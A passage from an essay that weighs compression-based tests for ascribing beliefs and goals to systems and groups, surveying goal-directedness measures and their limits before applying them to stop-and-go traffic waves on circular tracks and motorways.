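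So the gain of 9.9 bits is a gain over one family of rivals, and not over the best rival.

The grid experiments also test only for goals. The agent model's map is always correct, so its beliefs never differ from the facts. The general theory allows an agent to have a mistaken model of its surroundings and to correct it by Bayes' rule. We could look for beliefs in the grid by moving a balloon while a triangle can't see it. If the triangle went to the old location, its behavior would be easier to describe if we could say where it thought the balloon was.

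Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a different test for beliefs. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.) They assume we know how a system's internal states change, and try to match each state with a belief. The match is consistent if, whenever the system receives new information, its next state corresponds to the belief Bayes' rule requires. To count as an agent, the system must also act optimally for some goal, given those beliefs. The beliefs can be false, as long as the system updates them correctly.

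This method reveals something that we may not see from behaviour alone, but it doesn't test whether a simpler description is available. For instance, we can interpret a machine that counts heads and tails as having beliefs about whether a coin is biased, but the description "it counts heads and tails" is shorter and predicts everything the machine does. The method is also hard to apply to a crowd, because we would first have to decide what the crowd's internal states are.

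### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general measure, also based on Dennett. It measures how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a goal, represented as a utility function U that scores each outcome.

A goal doesn't determine behaviour unless we also know how good the system is at pursuing it. For each average score a system could achieve, the method uses the most random way of behaving that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected score). If β is 0, the system chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always chooses the best option.

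The measure, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, D is one of its decisions, Pa_D is the information it has when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The maximum is over all the goal-based models π* just described, and E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

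In their main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because knowing where the cheese is makes its behaviour equally predictable.

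The second term in the formula is the log probability of a decision made purely at random, so MEG's baseline is random choice rather than a rival model. The mouse's 0.28 bits equals the saving per dot from describing a bar code with 20% noise. Both figures are savings against a bit map, so MEG measures what Dennett's original test requires but not what the compression reply requires.

Suppose a thermostat always switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. If each choice is the only one that keeps the temperature near the setting, the thermostat has the highest possible MEG, 1 bit per decision. But the rule "on when cold, off when warm" also saves 1 bit per decision, so the gain over this rival is zero. For any system, we can subtract the rival's saving against random choice from the MEG, with both in bits. We should also subtract any extra bits needed to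 state the goal, because MEG doesn't account for the length of the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

They tested the measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower its MEG. MEG for the stated goal also fell when they enlarged the target area, because more ways of behaving would then succeed, making success weaker evidence of a goal. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target, as if it cared only about that part.

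The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. If they leave out the outcome the system pursues, its MEG may be misleadingly low. If they let the goal refer to the system's own actions, anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the highest possible score. The next section covers this problem along with trivial goals.

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

A system can fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

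GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the system's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from random choices, and R_c is the score it would get if it made full use of its abilities. They estimate R_c by testing each ability separately. Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 17.5 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.8. The baseline is again random choice, and the result is a proportion, not a number of bits.

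In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a language model's moves through a maze with the best possible moves, and examine its internal states for information about where it is and where it plans to go. In one set of mazes they placed a key that opened nothing, and 75% of the model's mistaken moves went towards it. If we described the model's behaviour using only the intended goal, we would have to list these mistakes one by one. We could shorten the description by adding an attraction to the key, which could be either a second goal or a simple reaction to keys.

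Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), however, argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether a tennis player wants just to win or to win within a certain time. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system.

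Counting bits gives a partial answer. Adding "within two hours" to the tennis player's goal makes the description longer, so we should add it only if the better predictions save more bits than the extra words add. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation we can test, counting bits won't distinguish them, but we saw with Ella that someone can be a believer even when exactly what they believe is unsettled. Choosing the candidates remains a problem, because we can compare only goals that someone has thought of. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that would let us measure them as something researchers still need.

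### A measure for groups

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that measures for a single agent quickly become unmanageable to calculate when agents respond to each other. If two mice are racing for the same cheese, what one should do depends on what it expects the other to do. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask instead whether we can replace the whole group with one agent and still predict what happens when we change something.

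One of their examples is a common kind of learning program with two parts. A critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses the actions the critic rates most highly. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the program as a whole behaves like a single agent that does. This description is shorter than one that mentions both parts, but it works only while the critic's ratings are accurate. If they aren't, the actor will still choose highly rated actions and miss the reward.

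They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point, but suffers from the world's total. The researchers changed how much individual citizens gained, as a tax might. They then tried to predict each country's new level of pollution by treating the country as a single agent whose preferences had the same general form as a citizen's. They compared three voting systems.

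| Voting system | Error when countries are agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters so that honesty pays | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen chosen at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents predicts pollution very well under the first two systems and slightly worse than the baseline under the third. But the baseline just predicts that pollution will stay at its level before the change, and there are much stronger rivals. Under the first system, the country chooses the level that gives its citizens the highest total benefit. Preferences of the form the researchers use add up to a preference of the same form, so the country's goal is the sum of its citizens' goals. For the second system, a natural rival is "each country does what its median citizen wants". List and Pettit wouldn't count a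 country as an agent in its own right if it just followed its citizens like this.

Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The network hasn't been counted, but it is part of the interpretation, so a count in bits should include it too. The simulation, which they present as a proof of concept, shows that treating a group as one agent can predict its behaviour accurately, but not that this description is the shortest.

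### A procedure for collectives

We can combine these methods into a test for group beliefs. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) is about experiments on individual people, but it usefully divides the work into a model of the task, a model of the agent and a statistical model that connects them to the data. For a group, the steps are as follows.

1. **Choose the group's inputs and outputs.** The outputs should be things the group does as a whole, such as which exit most of a crowd uses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of termites: it may be unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but this goal could predict what the colony does. We would look for it in the growth of the mound and not in each termite's steps.
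2. **Fix the candidate goals and beliefs before looking at the results.** If there are *n* equally plausible candidates, naming one takes log₂ *n* bits. A goal shouldn't just repeat the outputs it is supposed to predict.
3. **Turn each candidate into probabilities.** As in the grid, we can assume that the group usually does what is best given its goal and beliefs, and estimate how often it doesn't.
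4. **Fit all the rivals.** These include the bit map, models of the members with their own beliefs and goals, and rules for the group as a whole. They should have the same information as the belief description and the same freedom to learn or change over time.
5. **Score every description on held-out data**, meaning data that nobody used to fit it. Some of these data should come from new conditions, for example with an exit blocked or the food moved, because a false description may work only in familiar ones.
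6. **Subtract the belief description's total from that of the best rival.** Both totals include the bits needed to state the description.

Suppose we do this for a flock that chooses between two feeding sites. We record 400 rounds, fit the descriptions to the first 200, and use them to predict which site the majority will choose in the other 200. The figures below are invented, and we assume that each description's confidence matches its accuracy.

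| Description | Correct predictions | Bits to state it | Bits for the outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit map | – | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| "The flock goes where there was more food last time" | 80% | 20 | 144 | 164 |
| Model of the individual birds | 85% | 40 | 122 | 162 |
| Group goal and beliefs | 90% | 60 | 94 | 154 |

The group description beats the bit map by 46 bits, but its compression gain is only 8 bits because the model of the individual birds is nearly as good. The group description takes 20 more bits to state than that model but saves about 0.14 bits per round, so it makes up the difference after about 140 rounds. If it kept predicting equally well for 2,000 rounds, the gain would be about 260 bits. With a short recording, we could easily reject a group belief that a longer recording would support.

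A group description can also be shorter than its rival by chance. As with Dennett's frames, this is unlikely for a description fixed in advance, at least if the rival's probabilities are correct. But someone who tries a thousand group beliefs may well find one that gives a description 10 bits shorter, so its length should include the about 10 bits needed to specify one of a thousand candidates.

Even a large gain is provisional, because someone may later find a shorter description of the flock that doesn't attribute to it beliefs or goals of its own.

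## Where the count fails: choice of language, trivial goals and computing time

We can't rule out that a shorter description exists, however hard we search, because no program can find the shortest description of every string. If one could, we could build it into another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. This new program might take only a few thousand bits, but it would itself be a description of that string, which is a contradiction. The more usual proof, which *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) mentions, relies on the fact that no program can tell in general whether another program will ever stop.

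We can still approach the length of the shortest program from above by running more and more programs and keeping the shortest one that has so far printed the data. But a shorter program that is still running might yet print them. A compression gain is the difference between two such lengths, so our estimate of it can be too high or too low.

This is a bigger problem for the compression reply than for Dennett, who needs only one description shorter than the bit map. To show that a crowd has beliefs, we would have to show that no description without group beliefs does better, and there is no general way to do that. The best fix is to state which rival descriptions we have searched. For example, we could claim that a belief description beats every rule that reacts only to the square ahead. Anyone can check that claim, although it is weaker than a claim about all possible rivals.

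### The choice of language

The length of a description also depends on the language we write it in. A result called the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two ordinary programming languages U and V, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *s*,

|K_U(*s*) − K_V(*s*)| ≤ *c*,

where K_U(*s*) is the length of the shortest program in U that prints *s*. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the languages LISP and Python as an example. We can turn any Python program into a LISP program by putting a Python interpreter, written in LISP, in front of it. The interpreter adds the same number of bits whether the string is short or long, so for long enough strings it hardly matters.

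Records of behaviour may be too short to make the choice of language unimportant. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the theorem's discoverers, supposed that the lengths given by "reasonable" languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). A gain is the difference between two lengths, so if a new language can change each length by up to *c*, it can change the gain by up to 2*c*. If *c* is 200, a gain of less than 400 bits could become a loss.

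All the gains in the grid experiments were below 50 bits. Orseau, McGill and Legg didn't calculate them in a general programming language, but their choice of probabilities affects the gains much as a choice of language would. Naming the magenta balloon took 2 bits because they treated four goals as equally likely. Someone who gave that goal a probability of 1 in 1,024 would need 10 bits to name it, which would reduce the gain for the straight path from 9.9 bits to about 2.

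One can also cheat by designing a language that favours a chosen string. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to do this by changing what one very short program does in an ordinary language, so that it prints the string. Any sequence can therefore be as simple as possible on some machine, as *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out. Someone who wanted to show that jams have minds could use a language with a single symbol for "the jam wants to survive" and everything that follows from it. This is like sending Dennett's frame F as the letter "F", except that the name is now part of the language.

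We could try to exclude such languages by requiring that a short program in a reference language can interpret them. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that we would then have to choose the reference language. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* says that the constant has a reasonable size for reasonable machines, but this doesn't tell us which machines are reasonable. The best we can do is choose an ordinary language before looking at the data, use it for every system, and check that the gain remains positive in several other ordinary languages.

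The choice of language would be a bigger problem if we measured how intelligently a system pursues its goals, instead of comparing predictions as the compression test does. If we predict a sequence by giving more weight to shorter programs, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such limit exists for a well-known formal measure of intelligence, which they call entirely subjective.

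### A planner inside the rival

An agent description states a goal and leaves the receiver to work out which actions best achieve it. A program that works out these actions is a planner. If the rival description can be any program, it can contain a planner too. For example, "calculate the moves that reach the magenta balloon soonest, then print them" specifies the triangle's outputs directly, so it formally describes a device.

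Orseau and colleagues recognise that the invariance theorem limits the gain from describing a system as an agent rather than a device. A device description that includes a planner is longer than the agent description only by the length of the planner, so the gain can't exceed that length, however long the record is. A simple planner that tries every sequence of actions, scores the results and keeps the best might take a few hundred bits in an ordinary language. In a language with a built-in planning command, the limit would be close to zero.

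By this standard, describing even people in terms of beliefs would gain little, because a rival program that describes a person could also contain a planner. Defenders of the compression reply can answer that a program that scores outcomes and searches for actions leading to the best ones describes the system in terms of goals, whatever we call it, so the rival program has to do without such a search.

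This repair leaves some unclear cases. "It takes the shortest route" also requires a search, and we saw that light can take the quickest path without having a goal. The case for belief is stronger if the search has to use a map that can be wrong, as with a triangle that goes to where a balloon used to be.

### Wanting to do exactly what one does

We can describe any system as wanting to do exactly what it does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that we can't exclude such trivial goals just by preferring simpler explanations. They were interested in AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them.

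They divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function R scores the actions available in each situation, and a planner *p* turns these scores into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. They call the behaviour π and assume we already know what the person would do in every situation. An explanation fits if *p*(R) = π.

Suppose a bird always flies to the site with seeds. Here are four explanations that fit:

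- The bird wants seeds and chooses well.
- The bird hates seeds and always chooses what it likes least.
- The bird's planner ignores its goals and sends it to the seeds regardless.
- The bird wants only to do whatever π specifies, and succeeds.

We might expect the first to be clearly the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it needn't be:

1. From any explanation that fits, we can calculate π by running the planner on the reward function. So the shortest description of π is at most a few bits longer than the shortest explanation.
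2. From π, a short program can construct a planner that ignores its goals, or a reward function that gives one point for following π.
3. So these trivial explanations are at most a few bits longer than the simplest one that fits.

Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds only a few bits to the description. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a bird that wants seeds from one that hates them and chooses what it hates. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes a language in which these operations are short, and they admit that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

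They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is much longer than the trivial ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify such differences. The arguments for this conjecture are mostly qualitative, so it is less secure than the theorem.

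The theorem is a weaker objection to the compression reply than it may seem, because a trivial goal produces no gain in compression. "It wants to do exactly what it does" has to include a description of what it does, so it can't be shorter than the best description of the behaviour by itself. The theorem does defeat measures that don't count the bits needed to state the goal, such as maximum-entropy goal-directedness.

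But the theorem limits what we can learn from a gain. If "the flock wants seeds" beats its rival by 300 bits, "the flock hates seeds and chooses perversely" beats that rival by nearly as much. Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural example, in which Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The same move fits both explanations, even though they give her completely different goals and beliefs.

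In practice, we would learn more by watching Alice in other situations, but only because we already make assumptions about what people want and how they reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from behaviour alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. Dennett's rules for ascribing beliefs and desires are assumptions of this kind.

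We have no comparable assumptions about what a jam ought to want. For groups, the best fix comes from our procedure for collectives, where we assumed that the group usually does what is best for its goal and excluded goals that just restate its behaviour. This rules out perverse and trivial explanations, but if a system makes the same mistake repeatedly, we may infer the wrong goal.

### Every system is optimal for something

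In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo ask which systems we can treat as rational agents if we look only at their behaviour. They give the proofs in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they assume we know how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs.

To interpret a system, we imagine an environment and an event in it that counts as success. The environment can be completely unlike the real one, since it represents what the system supposedly believes. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

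They prove three main results. The first is that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For instance, all behaviour is equally good in an environment where success never happens, so we can interpret anything, including a lectern, as a rational agent that believes its situation is hopeless.

They also show that an imagined environment can make one behaviour *uniquely* best if and only if that behaviour is deterministic, meaning the system never chooses at random. A random behaviour is a mixture of other behaviours, and at least one of those must do as well as the mixture, so the mixture can't be uniquely best. For a deterministic system, they construct an environment that offers a 75% chance of success at every step as long as the system keeps to its actual behaviour, but makes success impossible after a single departure. The system is certain to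 succeed eventually, whereas one that departs at the tenth step has about a one in a million chance (¼ to the tenth power) of never succeeding.

Their last result is that a permissible interpretation remains permissible after the system receives new information, provided that we update its supposed beliefs by Bayes' rule and assume that it hasn't yet succeeded. The second condition makes sense because the system's later actions matter only if it hasn't yet succeeded. So requiring beliefs to change rationally doesn't help exclude the trivial interpretations.

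The last two results can fail for systems with limited abilities. Suppose a driver with no memory wants to take the second exit from a motorway but can't tell the exits apart. The driver's only optimal strategy is to turn off at random, with a probability of one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. We also can't ascribe beliefs to the driver that update in the required way.

In the companion paper, McGregor and colleagues question whether Orseau and colleagues' method can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. The method assumes we already have well-defined classes of agents and devices. But if we allow every possible goal and belief, every deterministic system is the unique best solution to some problem, so optimal behaviour can't be the mark of an agent.

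This is a good argument against any test that requires only that some interpretation fit, but it is weaker against a test that counts bits. The environment in McGregor and colleagues' proof has to specify everything the system does, so describing that environment takes at least about as many bits as describing the system's behaviour directly. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet identify which interpretations are better, and they doubt that the one in their proof would often be useful. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real agents can remember and calculate. Counting bits is another way to rank interpretations, but it doesn't restore a sharp line between agents and devices, because the choice of language still affects close cases.

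### Short to state, slow to work out

A goal can be short to state but take a very long time to plan from. To predict moves from "White wants to win", a receiver who considers 30 moves at each turn and looks ten turns ahead has to examine 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, sequences of moves. Similarly, to predict AlphaGo's moves from "it wants to win at Go", the receiver would have to play Go about as well as AlphaGo does.

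One way to count this work is to add the logarithm of the computing time to the length of the program:

cost = length in bits + log₂(number of steps).

If examining each sequence takes one step, the chess search adds 49 bits. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) builds this penalty for computing time into a speed prior, a way of assigning probabilities that favours short, fast programs. Each program's weight is 2^(−length) divided by the number of steps it takes. The strings that no program can produce within *t* steps have a total probability of at most 1/*t*. These probabilities are computable, unlike the length of the shortest program, but calculating them can take too long to be practical.

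Orseau and colleagues considered using a speed prior for devices, which penalizes a device for the time it spends computing. This makes it harder to hide a planner in a device. But agent descriptions still carry no penalty for planning time. If we can redescribe any device as an agent, we can avoid the penalty that way, and everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalizing agents more, for example by counting twice the bits needed to state a goal.

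In an invented example, a device's rule takes 500 bits to state and a billion steps to run. The running time adds about 30 bits, for a total of about 530. We compare this rule with three possible goals.

| Goal | Cost before the correction | Cost after the correction | Shorter description after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trivial goal that restates the rule | 500 | 1,000 | Device |
| A simple goal | 20 | 40 | Agent |
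| A detailed goal | 300 | 600 | Device |

Before the correction, even the trivial goal scores better than the device. Counting the goal's bits twice fixes this, but it also rejects the detailed goal, even though that goal takes 200 fewer bits to state than the rule. The theory doesn't require the factor to be exactly two, so there is little reason to trust a verdict that depends on it.

It would be fairer to count computing time for both descriptions, but we would still have to decide how many steps equal one bit. If we added the logarithm of the number of steps to the length, a description that is 100 bits shorter would win even if it took 2⁹⁹ times as long to use. If we added the number of steps instead, a million steps would count as much as a million bits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that neither method rules out trivial explanations, since a planner that ignores its goals takes hardly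 any longer to run than the behaviour it produces.

The best solution is to report length and computing time separately. If the belief description is both shorter and faster to use than its rival, it is better however the two measures are weighted. The Earthling's prediction about Mrs. Gardner's husband easily meets this condition.

### Why longer records can stop helping

Recording the same behaviour for longer can increase the gain and so make the choice of language less important, but only while the rival keeps making more errors than the belief description. If the rival can learn from the record, it may eventually predict just as well.

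Suppose a triangle always takes the best route to one of four balloons, and there is one best move from each of 20 squares. This time, the device model can give each square its own move. If all its rules are equally likely at the start, recording the triangle's first move from each square takes 2 bits per square, or 40 bits in all. After that, the device model predicts every move correctly. The agent description needs 2 bits to name the balloon, and we assume it makes no errors. If we then move the balloons, we have to record all 20 moves again for the device model, but the agent description still works.

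| Record | Moves | Device (bits) | Agent (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layout, each square once | 20 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| One layout, each square 1,000 times | 20,000 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Ten layouts, each square once | 200 | 400 | 2 | 398 |

Two hundred moves in new conditions therefore produce ten times the gain of 20,000 moves in familiar ones. The levelling-off follows from a general result that Orseau and colleagues use. If the best rule in a mixture has a starting probability *w*, the mixture needs at most log₂(1/*w*) more bits than that rule does. Here *w* is 4⁻²⁰, which gives the 40 bits. The device mixture in their experiments allows for random moves, so it never gives any move a probability of 1. But after a thousand identical moves in the same situation, recording the next one takes only about 0.004 bits.

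This also qualifies our earlier estimate that the flock's gain would reach 260 bits after 2,000 rounds. We assumed that the model of the individual birds would stay wrong 15% of the time. If its errors could be used to improve it, the gain might stop growing much sooner.

New conditions help only if the best rival description doesn't already predict what happens in them. In an open grid, the rule "move to the neighbouring square nearest the balloon" predicts the triangle's moves wherever the balloons are, so the 398 bits would mostly disappear. The rule would fail if walls forced the triangle to move away from the balloon before approaching it. A good experimenter therefore looks for situations where the belief description and its best current rival make different predictions.

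### Verdicts that survive

Some results of the test are the same for any reasonable language and any reasonable way of counting computing time. The lectern and the wall-following triangle fail, because ascribing beliefs or wants to them makes the description longer and adds calculation without improving the predictions. People pass, because their beliefs and desires let us predict what they will do in a wide variety of new situations, with far less data and calculation than a physical description would need. For people to pass, though, we must count a rival description that contains a hidden planner as a description in terms of goals.

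The test gives no clear result for the thermostat, because a small change in the language could change which description is shorter. The gains of 9.9 bits for the triangle's straight path and 8 bits for the invented flock are also too small to be conclusive. Even with a much larger gain, we would need normative assumptions to say which of several possible goals a system has.

For a group, a convincing gain would probably have to be several hundred bits. It would also have to stay positive when we change the language or penalize computing time. Much of the gain should come from conditions in which the best rival fails.

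## Traffic waves

Traffic waves are a good case for the compression test. Researchers have filmed them from above, so we know what the individual cars did. They also have equations that reproduce the waves, which give us strong alternatives to compare with any description that attributes desires to the jam.

### A jam without an obstacle

People usually blame a jam on a bottleneck, such as an on-ramp or a tunnel. In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) tested whether a jam can form without one. They put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres round, which left about 10.5 metres of road per car, including the car itself. They asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 km/h and follow the car ahead safely. A camera in the middle filmed all the cars at once.

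For a while the cars went round evenly. Then the gaps between them began to vary slightly, and the differences grew until several drivers had to stop. Three minutes into the experiment, five cars were in a jam, while cars elsewhere on the track were moving freely at about 40 km/h. As the driver at the front of the jam pulled away, another driver reached the back, so the jam travelled backwards round the track at about 20 km/h, keeping its size and speed. In a run with 23 cars, another jam formed and moved at the same speed.

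In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre track, and waves appeared every time.

*Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) reports that some traffic engineers believe that every jam has a bottleneck and that people who think otherwise haven't looked far enough for it. The jams on the circular tracks are strong evidence against this, because the tracks had no ramps, junctions or hills. But they don't show how most jams on real roads begin, because the researchers deliberately packed the cars close together. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) note in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that such tracks produced about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real roads usually do. Sugiyama and colleagues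 accept that bottlenecks often trigger jams, but think a bottleneck does this by raising the density of cars above a critical value, which was about 25 cars per kilometre at one point on a Japanese motorway.

### How small differences grow

Physicists had predicted the result from equations for how drivers respond to the car ahead. In the optimal velocity model, which Bando, Sugiyama and others published in 1995, each driver has a preferred speed that depends on the distance to the next car:

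d*v*ₙ/d*t* = *a* [V(*h*ₙ) − *v*ₙ].

Here *v*ₙ is the speed of car *n*, *h*ₙ is its distance from the car ahead, and V(*h*ₙ) is the speed its driver prefers at that distance. The driver accelerates when below that speed and brakes when above it. The number *a* measures how quickly drivers adjust. If *a* is 1 per second, adjusting takes about a second.

If all the cars are the same distance apart and all travel at the preferred speed, the equation gives nobody a reason to speed up or slow down. But this even flow is unstable if

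V′(*h*) > *a*/2,

where V′(*h*) is the increase in preferred speed for each extra metre of space. *A statistical mechanics approach to macroscopic limits of car-following traffic dynamics* (2021) gives the same condition the other way round, as a condition for stability. If *a* is 1 per second, a jam can form from a tiny disturbance when each extra metre makes drivers want to go more than 0.5 metres per second faster.

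To see where this condition comes from, we can use the method in *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay* and move each car a small distance *y*ₙ from its place in the even flow. For small distances, the equation becomes

d²*y*ₙ/d*t*² = *a* [V′(*h*)(*y*ₙ₊₁ − *y*ₙ) − d*y*ₙ/d*t*].

Now suppose these displacements rise and fall smoothly along the line of cars, like a wave, and that neighbouring cars differ by a small angle α in the cycle. The disturbance then grows at a rate of about

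α² V′(*h*) [V′(*h*)/*a* − ½].

The −½ reflects how drivers even out differences when they follow the car ahead, and V′(*h*)/*a* reflects their slowness to adjust. A driver who brakes late has to brake harder, and passes a bigger disturbance to the driver behind. The disturbance grows when the effect of slow adjustment is stronger than the evening out.

Real traffic tends to be unstable at medium densities, as *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) explains. At these densities, a slightly larger gap greatly changes the speed drivers choose, while on a nearly empty road or in very dense traffic it hardly matters. A disturbance too small to notice can therefore grow into a jam that seems to come from nowhere.

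### How fast a jam moves backwards

We can calculate how fast the edge of a jam moves without knowing anything about the drivers' reactions. If *q* is the flow in cars per hour and *k* is the density in cars per kilometre, the speed of the edge is

*c* = (*q*₂ − *q*₁)/(*k*₂ − *k*₁),

where 1 refers to the traffic on one side of the edge and 2 to the traffic on the other. The formula comes from a theory of traffic that Lighthill, Whitham and Richards developed in the 1950s.

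Suppose 1,800 cars an hour are approaching a jam at a density of 20 per kilometre, so they are travelling at 90 km/h. Inside the jam, the flow is 600 cars an hour at 100 per kilometre, so the cars are crawling at 6 km/h. The back edge of the jam then moves at

(600 − 1,800)/(100 − 20) = −15 km/h.

The minus sign means the edge moves against the traffic. We can check the answer by counting cars at the edge. Relative to an edge moving backwards at 15 km/h, the fast cars approach at 105 km/h and the slow ones move away at 21 km/h. In an hour, 105 × 20 = 2,100 cars reach the edge and 21 × 100 = 2,100 leave it, so no cars have appeared or vanished.

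The same formula applies to the front edge, where cars leave the jam. If they return to 90 km/h with 20 cars per kilometre, that edge also moves backwards at 15 km/h, and the jam keeps its length. If the approaching traffic then thins to 900 cars an hour, with 10 cars per kilometre, the back edge slows to 3.3 km/h while the front edge stays at 15 km/h, so a jam one kilometre long disappears in about five minutes.

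### Waves on real roads

Recent measurements agree well with these figures. *Constructing the fundamental diagrams of traffic flow from large-scale vehicle trajectory data* (2025) uses wave speeds of −15 km/h for a set of Japanese recordings and −16 km/h for an American set. The speed is also similar in very different kinds of traffic. For *Beyond Lanes* (2026), Agrawal, Asaithambi and colleagues used drones to film 550 metres of road in Chennai, where motorcycles, auto-rickshaws, cars and lorries mix without keeping to lanes. The waves there moved backwards at 13 to 16 km/h, within the 12 to 20 km/h range that earlier studies had found elsewhere.

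The largest of these studies covers nearly seven kilometres of motorway in Tennessee. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024) analyses six days of recordings from 2022 and counts traffic below a chosen speed as part of a wave. With that threshold at 15 mph (24 km/h), the edge of the wave where cars slowed down moved backwards at 19 to 21 km/h on average, depending on the lane. These averages leave out waves that travelled less than half a mile, whose speeds varied widely. In the innermost lane, 98.5% of the edges moved at a nearly constant speed, compared with 85% in the outermost lane, where ramps may disturb the traffic.

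A wave that moves this steadily is useful for prediction. If the jam is moving backwards at 15 km/h and a driver two kilometres behind it is doing 90 km/h, they approach each other at 105 km/h, so the driver will have to brake in about 69 seconds. We can predict this without knowing anything about the 40 or so cars in between.

The waves also merge, split and die out, so such predictions sometimes fail. The number of waves depends on where we set the limit. On one day in Tennessee, the innermost lane had 61 waves with the limit at 15 mph and 35 with the limit at 40 mph. The waves can still be real, just as tectonic plates are real despite their vague boundaries. But if each wave were a believer, the number of believers on the road would also depend on where we set the limit.

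### Counting the bits on the ring

Suppose we record the position of all 22 cars on the Japanese track once a second for three minutes, to the nearest metre. Each reading picks out one of 230 positions, so the bit map takes

22 × 180 × log₂ 230 ≈ 31,000 bits.

The car-following model can shorten this a great deal. We state the equation, the value of *a*, the preferred speeds, and the cars' starting positions and speeds. We then predict each reading from the ones before it and record the error. If no prediction is off by more than a metre, each error has three possible values and takes at most 1.6 bits to record, or about 6,300 bits in all. We can't avoid recording the errors by running the equation from the starting positions alone, because small errors grow in unstable traffic, just as small differences between the gaps do.

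The wave description is much shorter than the model but leaves out more. It gives the jam's position, length and speed, which isn't enough to locate every car to the nearest metre. Its advantage is clearer if we only want to know where the jam is. Suppose we record the position of the jam's midpoint once a second for two minutes after it forms. For the table, we assume a jam could move up to ten metres in either direction each second, and that its usual speed predicts each new position to within a metre.

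| Description | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Bit map | 940 |
| "The jam wants to move upstream" | 400, plus the bits needed to state the wish |
| "The jam moves upstream at 20 km/h" | 200 |
| "The jam wants to move upstream at 20 km/h" | 200, plus the bits needed to state the wish |

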